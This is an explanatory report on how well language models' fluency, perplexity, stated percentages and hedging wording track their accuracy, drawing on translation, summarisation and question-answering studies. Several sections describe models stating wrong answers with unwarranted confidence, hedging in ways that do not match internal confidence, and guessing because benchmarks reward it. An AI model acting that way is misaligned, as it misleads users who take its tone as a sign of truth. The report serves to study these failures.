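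Fluency and accuracy scores could still rise and fall together if systems that garble facts also garble grammar. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, using entries to an annual translation competition between 2020 and 2023. The entries covered 11,219 source segments, mostly single sentences, with about ten machine translations of each. Every translation started with 25 points for accuracy and 25 for fluency, and lost five for a major error and one for most minor ones. Across the whole collection, the two scores had a correlation of 0.39, so fluency accounted for about 15% of the variation in accuracy. Clumsy wording is therefore a real but weak sign of inaccuracy.

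Among translations of the same segment, however, the correlation was usually negative. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or flips within each group. It probably occurs because every system scores lower on both scales for hard segments, while among versions of one sentence, the more precise wording is often less natural. For "I issued you a refund of the book", a German version with the everyday verb for "gave" scored 23 for accuracy and 25 for fluency, while a version with the exact verb in a formal tense scored 25 for accuracy and 23 for fluency. So someone who generates several versions of a text and keeps the smoothest may lose some accuracy. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) gives a mathematical proof that such a tradeoff exists and demonstrates it on entries to the 2024 competition.

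Highly fluent text can still contain serious errors. One passage in Lim and colleagues' data is about Himiko, a giant object in a distant cluster of galaxies. A German translation of the passage scored 22.9 for fluency and 0 for accuracy. The translation ends with the claim that the relationship between "the Himiko and the Himiko monasteries" is still not understood.

### Why polish stops being informative

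When nearly all of a model's answers are fluent, fluency is little help in separating the true ones from the false ones. Suppose an older system gives 100 answers, 25 of them wrong, and that 15 of the wrong answers and 15 of the right ones are badly written. Using fluency as a confidence score gives an AUROC of 0.70, and checking the 30 badly written answers finds 15 of the 25 errors. Now suppose a newer system also gets 25 of 100 answers wrong, but only one of its answers is badly written. Even if that answer is wrong, the AUROC is only 0.52, and the other 24 errors are in fluent answers.

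Lim and colleagues' second collection, of translations by students, may show an early form of this effect. Accuracy and fluency were almost unrelated in these translations, with a correlation of −0.085, and the researchers suggest this is because too many sentences had top marks. About 64% got the maximum fluency score, compared with 56% of the machine translations. This gap is not large, so other differences between students and machines may also matter.

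Fluency is also easier to judge than consistency with the source. In *Don't Say What You Don't Know* (2022), pairs of annotators gave news summaries the same fluency score 89% of the time and the same consistency score 66% of the time. On a second set of summaries, the figures were 69% and 55%. Annotators may have agreed more on fluency partly because many summaries deserved a high fluency score.

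Published correlations between fluency and factual consistency are hard to find for summaries by current models. *Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (2026) had people rate both, but on only 20 medical summaries, too few for a reliable estimate. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared summaries by people and models on factual accuracy alone. Four automated checkers split each summary into individual claims and looked for support in outside sources. The human summaries scored higher by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. Earlier work had favored the models, but it may have counted errors differently. People often add true background that is not in the article, which lowers their scores if summaries are checked only against the article. The model summaries did worse when the standard was truth in the world, which matters to readers who take polished prose as a sign of truth.

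An automated quality score can be high even when a translation doesn't match its source. COMET, a widely used translation metric, is calculated from the source, the translation and a human reference translation. When Gain and colleagues scored good translations but replaced the source with an unrelated sentence, the average score for German to English fell only from 0.89 to 0.85. When they replaced the reference instead, it fell to 0.43. A high COMET score therefore mostly reflects agreement with the reference, so a translation that repeats a mistake in the reference may still score well.

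### Perplexity and correct answers

Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds the words of a text, on average. For an answer with $n$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a prompt $x$,

$$\mathrm{Perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},x)\right).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which means the model gave every token a probability of 1. Suppose a model answers "It opened in 1869", and the four tokens have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Their product is 0.1296, whose fourth root is 0.6, so the perplexity is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A model choosing among 1.67 equally likely tokens at every step would have the same perplexity.

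The probability a language model assigns to a text only loosely matches how fluent people find it. Lim and colleagues measured the total probability of each translation without its source and found that it overlapped only partly with human fluency ratings. One reason is that a long sentence has a lower total probability than a short one, even if both are idiomatic. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over tokens. When the probabilities also take the question into account, as in the formula above, perplexity is a form of internal confidence.

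Tao and colleagues computed perplexity for three open models in the benchmark that tested the models' wording. The AUROC for wording comes from the ordinary prompt.

| Model | Question set | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, wording | ECE, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | SimpleQA | 0.712 | 0.474 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss-120b | NQ-Open | 0.718 | 0.634 | 0.339 |
| gpt-oss-120b | PopQA | 0.811 | 0.679 | 0.324 |
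| Qwen3-235B | SimpleQA | 0.783 | 0.510 | 0.434 |
| Qwen3-235B | NQ-Open | 0.680 | 0.530 | 0.433 |
| Qwen3-235B | PopQA | 0.780 | 0.570 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA | 0.744 | 0.479 | 0.848 |
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Open | 0.729 | 0.501 | 0.585 |

Perplexity ranked the answers better than wording did in all eight cases, and it still did when the researchers told the models to hedge. Refusals affect both AUROC columns, so they probably don't explain the gap. The calibration errors are large in every case. Token probabilities from GPT-3, an older model, ranked its answers about as well. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.739 for the log-probability of GPT-3's answers on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions.

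None of this helps someone who sees only the finished text. Tao and colleagues note that commercial services usually hide the token probabilities needed to compute perplexity. A reader could run the text through an open model, but this would measure how predictable the text is to that model rather than to the one that wrote it, and the reader probably wouldn't have the original prompt.

Simple features of the visible text are poor indicators of accuracy. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) tested several of them on answers to TriviaQA questions from a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Answer length, final punctuation and the number of digits all had AUROC values close to or slightly below chance, while a signal from inside the same model reached 0.858.

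### When the likely wording is false

A common misconception can have low perplexity because its wording is typical of what the model learned. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is highly likely given the model's training text. The researchers wrote 817 questions to provoke such answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a vague but true statement about mirrors, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. In a multiple-choice version, the researchers scored each option by its likelihood, and no model did significantly better than guessing. These models are old, and the test was deliberately hard. For 437 of the questions, the researchers started with a larger set and removed those that GPT-3 consistently got right. The results show that likely wording can be false, but they don't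 measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 open models, the newest from the Llama 3 family. They varied the prompts in ways that should not affect the answer, such as reordering the options, and separated the answers a model kept from those it changed. In one example, a Llama 3 model chose tetracycline for a pregnant patient every time, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy, while another version of the model switched between answers.

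For each of the 16 models, the researchers compared the average perplexity of its right and wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, they found no systematic difference (p = 0.899). But perplexity did differ between stable and unstable answers on TruthfulQA and two other question sets (p < 0.001 for each). They conclude that perplexity and similar signals detect consistency, not correctness.

That conclusion is too strong for the other two sets, where perplexity also differed between right and wrong answers (p < 0.001 for medical questions and p = 0.039 for Wikipedia facts). Most errors on TruthfulQA are stable misconceptions, whereas the medical errors vary much more with the prompt. Perplexity can therefore help detect errors when a model is guessing, but may not help when it has learned something false. The test compares only 16 pairs of averages, so it can't show how well perplexity separates individual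 right and wrong answers. Ganesh and colleagues accept that it may do so better than their test suggests.

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) used two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They could examine the training text directly because all 1.3 trillion tokens are public. An answer's average log-probability, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity does, was the best single predictor of correctness on all three question sets. When half the answers were right and half wrong, a single cut-off on this measure classified 76% correctly on TriviaQA, 70% on CoQA and 64% on NQ-Open. Guessing would get 50% on each.

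The frequency of an answer's wording in the training data was a weaker and less consistent guide to correctness. Among less common answers, those with more frequent wording tended to be correct more often, but very common answers were often wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to memorised or formulaic phrases. Their main results counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer, so some answers marked wrong may have been right but worded differently.

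Long texts create another problem, because averaging can hide the model's uncertainty about the one word that matters. Suppose a 20-token sentence contains a date with a probability of 0.2, and its other 19 tokens have a probability of 0.9 each. Its perplexity is 1.20. A second 20-token sentence has a date with a probability of 0.9, but its phrasing is more unusual, so the other 19 tokens have a probability of 0.8 each. Its perplexity is 1.24, so the sentence with the doubtful date looks more reliable by this measure.

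*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares perplexity with accuracy in longer texts on science topics from Wikipedia. It measures accuracy with FactScore, which splits a text into individual claims and checks each one. Perplexity did not predict FactScore, and several texts with low perplexity had low FactScores. Some of the models were trained with privacy protection, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training record. They often produced text with lower perplexity than the model trained without it, but their average FactScores were lower.

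## Wording, stated percentages and internal signals

In Tao and colleagues' tests, perplexity separated right answers from wrong ones better than wording did, so the models' token probabilities contained information about accuracy that their sentences left out. Some information could also be lost earlier, if a model's internal activations differ between right and wrong answers but its probabilities don't. A model that gives a guess a lower probability might still state it as flatly as its other claims, or say "9 out of 10" when asked how sure it is. Researchers look for these losses by comparing the signals with each other and with the correct answers.

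### Three internal measures

Token probability is easiest to use when a question has a fixed set of options. The model gives each option's token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of option $k$. If options A to D have logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, and the model's internal confidence in A is 0.61.

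Confidence is harder to measure from probabilities in free text, because the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "It opened in 1869" and "The canal opened in 1869". A model could be sure of the date and still assign each sentence a low probability. Measures based on repeated answers avoid this problem by comparing meanings. The simplest is the agreement score that Liu and Cohan use, the share of further answers that don't contradict the original.

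Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures how widely the meanings of the answers spread. Suppose a model answers the question about the Suez Canal ten times:

| Answer | Times given |
|---|---|
| "1869" | 3 |
| "It opened in 1869" | 2 |
| "The canal opened in 1869" | 1 |
| "1859" | 3 |
| "1879" | 1 |

The calculation then goes as follows:

1. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares the answers. Two answers go into the same cluster if each follows from the other.
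2. The ten answers form three clusters: six for 1869, three for 1859 and one for 1879. Their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
3. The entropy of those shares is

$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90.$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if all ten differed in meaning. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 1.50 here, which overstates the model's uncertainty about the date.

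The entropy depends on the clustering rule and the formula. "November 1869" implies "1869", but not the other way round, so a rule that requires implication in both directions would put the two in separate clusters and raise the entropy. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates each cluster's probability from the token probabilities of its answers, then averages the negative logarithms of the cluster probabilities, weighting every cluster equally. With the shares above, that formula gives 1.34 instead of 0.90. Entropies from two papers may therefore be on different scales.

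Semantic entropy also gives one score for the whole question rather than a separate score for each answer. In the example, "1869" has an agreement score of 0.6 and "1859" has 0.3, but the entropy is 0.90 whichever one the user receives.

These measures need different kinds of access to the model. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) separates "white-box" methods, which use token probabilities or internal activations, from "black-box" methods, which need only the model's output. Agreement among answers is a black-box measure, so anyone who has the original question and can rerun the model can compute it.

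### Stated percentages on hard questions

The black-box method that needs the least compute is to ask the model how sure it is. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, models state their confidence as a percentage with each answer. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports each model's accuracy and a calibration error based on these percentages. The error is a root-mean-square version of ECE. It squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the root, so large gaps count for more.

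These are some of the leaderboard's scores on 24 November 2026. Most of the names come from a table in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduced the leaderboard as of 1 May 2026. The last column is 100 minus accuracy, which is roughly the error a model would have if its stated confidence were always 100%.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
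|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 54.8 | 39 | 45 |
| Ranked second | 46.5 | 20 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 92 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is barely better calibrated than a model that always gives 100% confidence. The second-ranked model has almost the same accuracy and less than half the calibration error, so strong models don't have to be this overconfident. Weaker models have larger calibration errors partly because they get more questions wrong. A model can lower its calibration error by answering more questions correctly, even if it still gives 95% confidence for every answer.

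HLE probably makes models look more overconfident than they would be on ordinary questions. It includes only questions that several leading models of the time answered incorrectly, which favours questions with a tempting wrong answer. Some of the answer key is also wrong. A FutureHouse investigation suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, according to a version of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* with figures from February 2026.

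In *HLE-Verified* (February 2026), revising faulty benchmark questions raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on those questions from 19% to 49% and lowered its calibration error from 74 to 45. On the full set, the error fell from 56 to 49. Faulty questions therefore account for some of the measured overconfidence, but most of it remains after the corrections.

Comparable figures for SimpleQA from late 2026 are hard to find, but studies of other tasks show that a model can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), from August, asked models to distinguish photographs of people from AI-generated portraits. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, while Llama 4 Maverick's average confidence was 87.5% and its accuracy was 58.3%. A month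 later, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on question answering. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all of its answers a confidence of 90% to 100%, and the models in general were right far less often than such scores imply. The confidence scores from Anthropic's Fable 5 were more spread out.

A model's confidence scores can have a low average error without separating right answers from wrong ones. In the portrait study, most models from June 2026 gave nearly the same average confidence to their right and wrong answers. The largest gap was 7.8 points among the June models and 12.4 among the July models.

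Badly calibrated confidence scores can still help rank answers. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra about 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. The model greatly overestimated how many it could resolve, but its scores were somewhat useful for picking the promising ones.

Ranking answers by confidence can also fail completely. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. Sending a human checker the low-confidence answers from Gemini, GPT-4o or Grok would have been a poor way to catch errors. The task is narrow and built around a case in which formal writing misleads the models about the writer's age, so the reversal may not be common.

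*ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) compared 15 models on 200 private questions using the Brier score, where lower is better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, newer models were not always better than older ones, and several models did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline. A fairly accurate model can do worse than random guessing if it is overconfident. On questions with four options, guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.19, while a model that is right 70% of the time but always claims 95% scores 0.27. More reasoning generally improved the scores, and two models did better than the study's one human tester.

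In longer tasks, a model's stated confidence may predict success little better than much simpler information does. Lin, Lan and colleagues tested four models as agents on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' own confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number.

### Scores out of ten and the probabilities behind them

None of these studies shows whether the models' own probabilities were equally overconfident. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues directly compared models' probabilities with their stated confidence, using 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and ten tasks. The models scored their confidence in each answer from 0 (none) to 10 (full). The researchers call these scores "linguistic confidence", but in this report's terms they are numerical confidence, so the study does not test tone.

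Eight of the tasks had fixed options, so the researchers could compare each score with the softmax probability of the chosen option. The average correlation across individual answers was 0.135. A correlation of that size would mean differences in internal probability account for about 2% of the variation in the scores.

The relationship looks much stronger in averages. When the researchers averaged the scores and probabilities for each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation was 0.483. But a model may give higher scores on easy tasks than on hard ones without distinguishing the individual answers within a task. The lower figure, for individual answers, is therefore the relevant one for someone deciding which answer to check.

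Half of the comparison concerned instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw "base" model into one that follows requests. The stated scores of instruction-tuned models were less well calibrated than those of base models, with an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191. They correlated slightly more with internal probability (0.172 against 0.118), but that difference could be due to chance. The next section covers why this training raises confidence.

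Zhang and colleagues explain the weak link by calling stated confidence a "lossy channel". A small example shows what a channel like this can lose. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 0.9 in 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.5 in another 50, of which 25 are right. Its internal confidence is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.74. The stated scores could then turn out in different ways:

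- If the model states 9 for the first group and 8 for the second, the AUROC is still 0.74, because the order is the same. ECE rises from 0 to 0.15, because answers that are right half the time now carry a score of 80%.
- If it states 9 for all 100 answers, the AUROC falls to 0.5. No later adjustment can recover the difference between the groups from the scores alone.

The study found many cases close to the second one. Small base models often gave almost only scores of 8 or 10, and instruction-tuned models' scores also clustered near the top of the scale. More widely spread scores tended to correlate better with internal probability, but they also tended to be further from it in absolute terms. Some of the weak correlation comes from the internal probabilities themselves. In many of the larger instruction-tuned models, these were close to 1 for nearly every answer, which left little variation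 for any score to follow.

When the researchers added criticism, approval or irrelevant text before a question, stated confidence rose and became less correlated with internal probability.

A smaller experiment suggests that expressing confidence in words loses more information than expressing it in numbers. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-nano, and the most common answer was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each answer by one of three confidence labels ("Very confident", "Moderately confident" or "Uncertain") raised accuracy to 75.3%, while weighting by confidence scores from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%. The labels varied much less than the scores. The experiment used one small model, and the researchers offer the result only as an illustration.

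### Whether wording follows internal confidence

The usual measure of faithful calibration comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, an earlier paper than the one by Yona, Geva and Matias. It splits a response $R$ to a question $Q$ into its assertions, $A(R)$, and compares two numbers for each:

$$\mathrm{faithfulness}_M(R;Q)=1-\frac{1}{|A(R)|}\sum_{A\in A(R)}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A;R,Q)-\mathrm{conf}_M(A)\bigr|$$

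The decisiveness of an assertion, $\mathrm{dec}$, is the probability that a reader would assign to the assertion being true after seeing only the response. The confidence of model $M$ in the assertion, $\mathrm{conf}_M$, is the share of 20 further answers that don't contradict it. The researchers used Gemini Ultra to judge both.

Their example is a response that calls Barack Obama an American politician and then adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." Suppose the first assertion has a decisiveness and a confidence of 1, and the second has a decisiveness of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so faithfulness is 0.8. The measure penalises the needless hedge as much as it would an unhedged assertion in which the model had a confidence of only 0.6.

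Average faithfulness depends on how often a model is uncertain, so a model that is nearly always confident gets a high average by never hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted answers into ten confidence levels and weighted each level equally. They call the resulting score cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation). A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5.

The study tested five models from the GPT and Gemini families on PopQA and Natural Questions. With an ordinary prompt, scores ran from 0.52 to 0.57 because the models never hedged, even when their repeated answers disagreed. Instructions to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but most scores stayed below 0.60. The models hedged some answers they gave consistently and stated others without hedging even though those answers changed between attempts. These models are now more than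 two years old, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest.

Vague wording can also score high on this scale. Under the formula, a model that made every answer sound 50% sure would score 0.75, because 0.5 is on average 0.25 away from confidence levels spread evenly between 0 and 1. That is higher than any score in the study, although readers could not use such a model's tone to tell which answers were doubtful. A cMFG of 0.70 is therefore weak evidence that wording follows internal confidence. The correlation between the two is more informative, and Yona and colleagues found that it was weak even for the best combinations of model and prompt.

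Ghafouri and colleagues found a similar gap in longer text. They had GPT-4 assess political statements that PolitiFact had fact-checked, and compared the assertiveness of its explanations with an internal certainty score. People's ratings of assertiveness agreed well with an automated judge's, so the researchers could measure tone reliably, but both sets of ratings were at most weakly related to internal certainty. The "internal" score was the model's own uncertainty rating, adjusted using answers of known accuracy, so it is closer to corrected numerical confidence than to a token probability.

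### A model's own use of its markers

A low faithfulness score could mean only that models and people interpret markers differently. Liu, Zong and colleagues allowed for such private meanings when they measured marker accuracy against answer keys, and in May 2026 Liu and Cohan did the same for internal confidence. They define the value of a marker $E$, for a model $M$ and a dataset $D$, as the average internal confidence of the sentences in which it appears:

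$$\mathrm{MIC}_{E,M,D}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,:\,E\in s}\mathrm{conf}_M(s)$$

Here $S$ is the number of sentences $s$ that contain the marker. They computed these values for 13 models on 11 datasets, using markers that appeared at least ten times and counting "no hedge" as a marker. They prompted the models to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain.

The values carried over fairly well to new questions from the same dataset, where the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets, the average error was between 0.12 and 0.29. So a reader who had learned what a model's "I think" meant on one topic would often misjudge it by more on another.

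The values were also close together, with a standard deviation within each dataset of between 8% and 29% of their mean. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's markers averaged 0.8, most would lie within about 0.06 of that. Liu and Cohan conclude that models struggle to distinguish markers by internal confidence. They rule out the possibility that the models were confident throughout because internal confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 in each task. But a few low values are enough to produce that range. If a model is confident in nearly all its sentences, the averages for most markers will be high and close together, even if it uses its rare doubtful phrases sensibly.

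At first sight, the order of the markers looks more stable. For most models, the rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68, far above the 0.21 that Liu, Zong and colleagues found when they ranked markers by accuracy. However, much of this stability depends on the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When the researchers removed "no hedge" from the list, the correlation usually fell sharply:

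| Model | Rank correlation with "no hedge" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

For most of these models, whether a sentence has a hedge indicates internal confidence more consistently than which hedge it has. A reader who ranks "probably" above "possibly" may be relying on a difference that doesn't hold on other topics. Qwen3-1.7B is an exception and one of the smallest models tested, so keeping hedges in a stable order across topics doesn't seem to require a powerful model.

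Liu and Cohan also found that unfaithful answers, those whose wording least matched the model's internal confidence, mostly contained high-value markers, and that answers with low-value markers were more often faithful. They suggest that models may use confident phrasing automatically, whatever their internal state, and that doubtful phrasing is more likely to reflect real uncertainty. Marker values were also generally lower in wrong answers than in right ones, so the markers carried some information about accuracy.

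### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a trace, before they answer. These traces often contain phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", which look like signs of doubt. In June 2026, *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* tested whether this language reflects a model's internal confidence, using seven models and five sets of questions in mathematics, science, law and other subjects.

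The tone of the traces changed little with accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small reasoning model, got 64% of the answers right on MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, and only 6% on HLE. Its average decisiveness was 0.67 on MuSR and 0.68 on HLE.

The study compared tone with three estimates of internal confidence:

- DeepConf uses the model's probabilities for the likeliest next tokens. Confidence is high when one token has most of the probability and the alternatives have very little.
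- RCC combines token probabilities with the model's internal activations, and carries uncertainty from earlier steps into later ones.
- Sampling consistency restarts the trace at a given step, generates ten continuations and counts how many agree with the original step.

The three often disagreed about the same trace. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf but only 0.10 with sampling consistency. A model's tone could therefore appear to match its confidence fairly well or hardly at all, depending on the estimator. The correlation with DeepConf may be higher partly because DeepConf closely follows the trace's wording, and a hesitant passage could easily contain less predictable words.

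Absolute faithfulness scores are even harder to interpret. DeepConf has no natural upper limit, so the researchers divide its raw value by 8 and cap the result at 1. A raw value of 6.4 becomes a confidence of 0.8, but would become 0.64 if they divided by 10. The choice of divisor therefore changes the gap between tone and confidence. The researchers describe their faithfulness scores, which are mostly between 0.64 and 0.78, as moderate. But as with cMFG, a model could reach similar scores by using the same moderately confident tone in every answer.

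The clearest evidence that a model's tone can change without a matching change in its internal confidence comes from pairs of models that differ only in reasoning training. The researchers compared the ordinary versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with versions that others had trained on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level science questions, Llama's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 with reasoning training, while its internal confidence rose slightly on both DeepConf and RCC. Qwen's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while its RCC score stayed at about 0.92 and its DeepConf score fell much less, from 0.91 to 0.82.

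These results concern the traces, not the final answers that most users read. Some hesitant phrases in a trace may serve mainly to start another check rather than to express doubt. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5's final answers became more informative when it reasoned first, and the June study does not contradict that.

### Errors that come with high internal confidence

Even perfectly faithful wording would leave some errors unhedged, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and hedging that answer would make the wording less faithful.

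Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) show in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that a model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it has the correct knowledge. They first tested whether a model had the knowledge to answer a question correctly, then measured its certainty when it gave a wrong answer. They found these high-certainty errors across models and datasets. Any method that detects hallucinations by looking for uncertainty, whether in the model's words or its probabilities, can miss them.

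Misleading text in the prompt can produce the same combination. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) gives the example of asking Qwen2.5-7B "Who is the president of the United States?" With no other information, the model answered "Joe Biden", which was correct when it was trained. When the prompt falsely stated that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model gave the invented name. A softmax over the five tokens listed for each case gives the first token a probability of about 98% without the false statement and more than 99.99% with it.

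The researchers tested this more widely with three open models. They took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had another model add plausible errors to the passages. Each model answered every question 15 times with no passage, with the correct passage and with the altered one. With altered passages, the models often gave consistently wrong answers. When an altered passage led a model to the wrong answer on a question it had mostly answered correctly on its own, its measured uncertainty stayed low. That measure used only the most confident tokens in each answer, so it could have missed doubt about a particular name or date.

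This kind of error matters for summaries because a summariser works from a text in its prompt. If that text contains a false claim, the model may repeat it with high internal confidence, and wording that matches that confidence would make the claim sound certain.

A model's activations can still contain signs of an error that its probabilities don't show. Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from these activations whether an answer was reliable, and the classifiers consistently did better than direct measures of token uncertainty. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because they learned from answers marked right or wrong and the uncertainty measures did not. But it suggests that some information about correctness is lost before the model produces a word, and that better hedging alone could not recover it.

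## How training and prompting shape tone

A language model first learns from a vast amount of text, in a stage called pretraining, and much of that text states facts plainly. A biography, for example, usually gives a date of birth without "I think". Many biographies use that sentence pattern, but a particular person's birthday may appear only once, so a model can learn the confident phrasing far better than the date. The model can therefore sound confident when it is wrong, even before developers do anything to influence its tone.

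In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyze errors about rare facts mathematically. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

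Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. This stage, called post-training, affects whether the model answers and how sure it sounds.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that confident errors survive post-training because of how the field grades its models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. The expected score for giving that answer is

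$$0.3\times 1+0.7\times 0=0.3,$$

while "I don't know" scores 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining, and a guess with no chance at all only ties. Developers who tune their models for such scores are therefore rewarding guesses. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", including Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

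A penalty for errors changes the result. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points and the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is $p-(1-p)c$. This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $c/(1+c)$. To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence threshold $t$, the test should therefore set the penalty at $t/(1-t)$. These are the expected scores for the answer with a 30% chance:

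| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.30 | Answer |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.125 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 | "I don't know" |

Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, and stating the confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. They think a separate test for hallucinations would help less, because a model that admits ignorance would still score worse on all the other benchmarks. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.

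Kalai and colleagues' argument is about whether a model answers, and only indirectly about its tone. A model that writes "I think it was 30 September, but I'm not sure" can earn the same point as one that states the date without hedging, if the grader checks only the date. Tao and colleagues used a grader that worked this way in their experiments. Right-or-wrong grading of this kind gives a model no reason to hedge, but it doesn't penalize hedging as it penalizes "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues criticize such grading for giving no credit for expressing uncertainty, but their proof covers only abstentions.

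Guessing can make a confident tone less informative. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 30% chance on each of the other 40. If it declines those 40, it scores 60 and all of its assertions are true. If it guesses in the same plain wording, its average score rises to 72, but on average only 72% of its assertions are true. A reader then has less reason to trust the tone of any answer, including the first 60, whose wording hasn't changed.

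### What raters and reward models prefer

Post-training can affect tone more directly when it uses people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. Developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will choose, then train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose assertive answers, the chat model can learn to sound assertive whether or not it is right.

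An early study, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), traced models' overconfidence to RLHF and found that the raters who compared answers were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. The study covered only English, and the chat models of that time are now obsolete.

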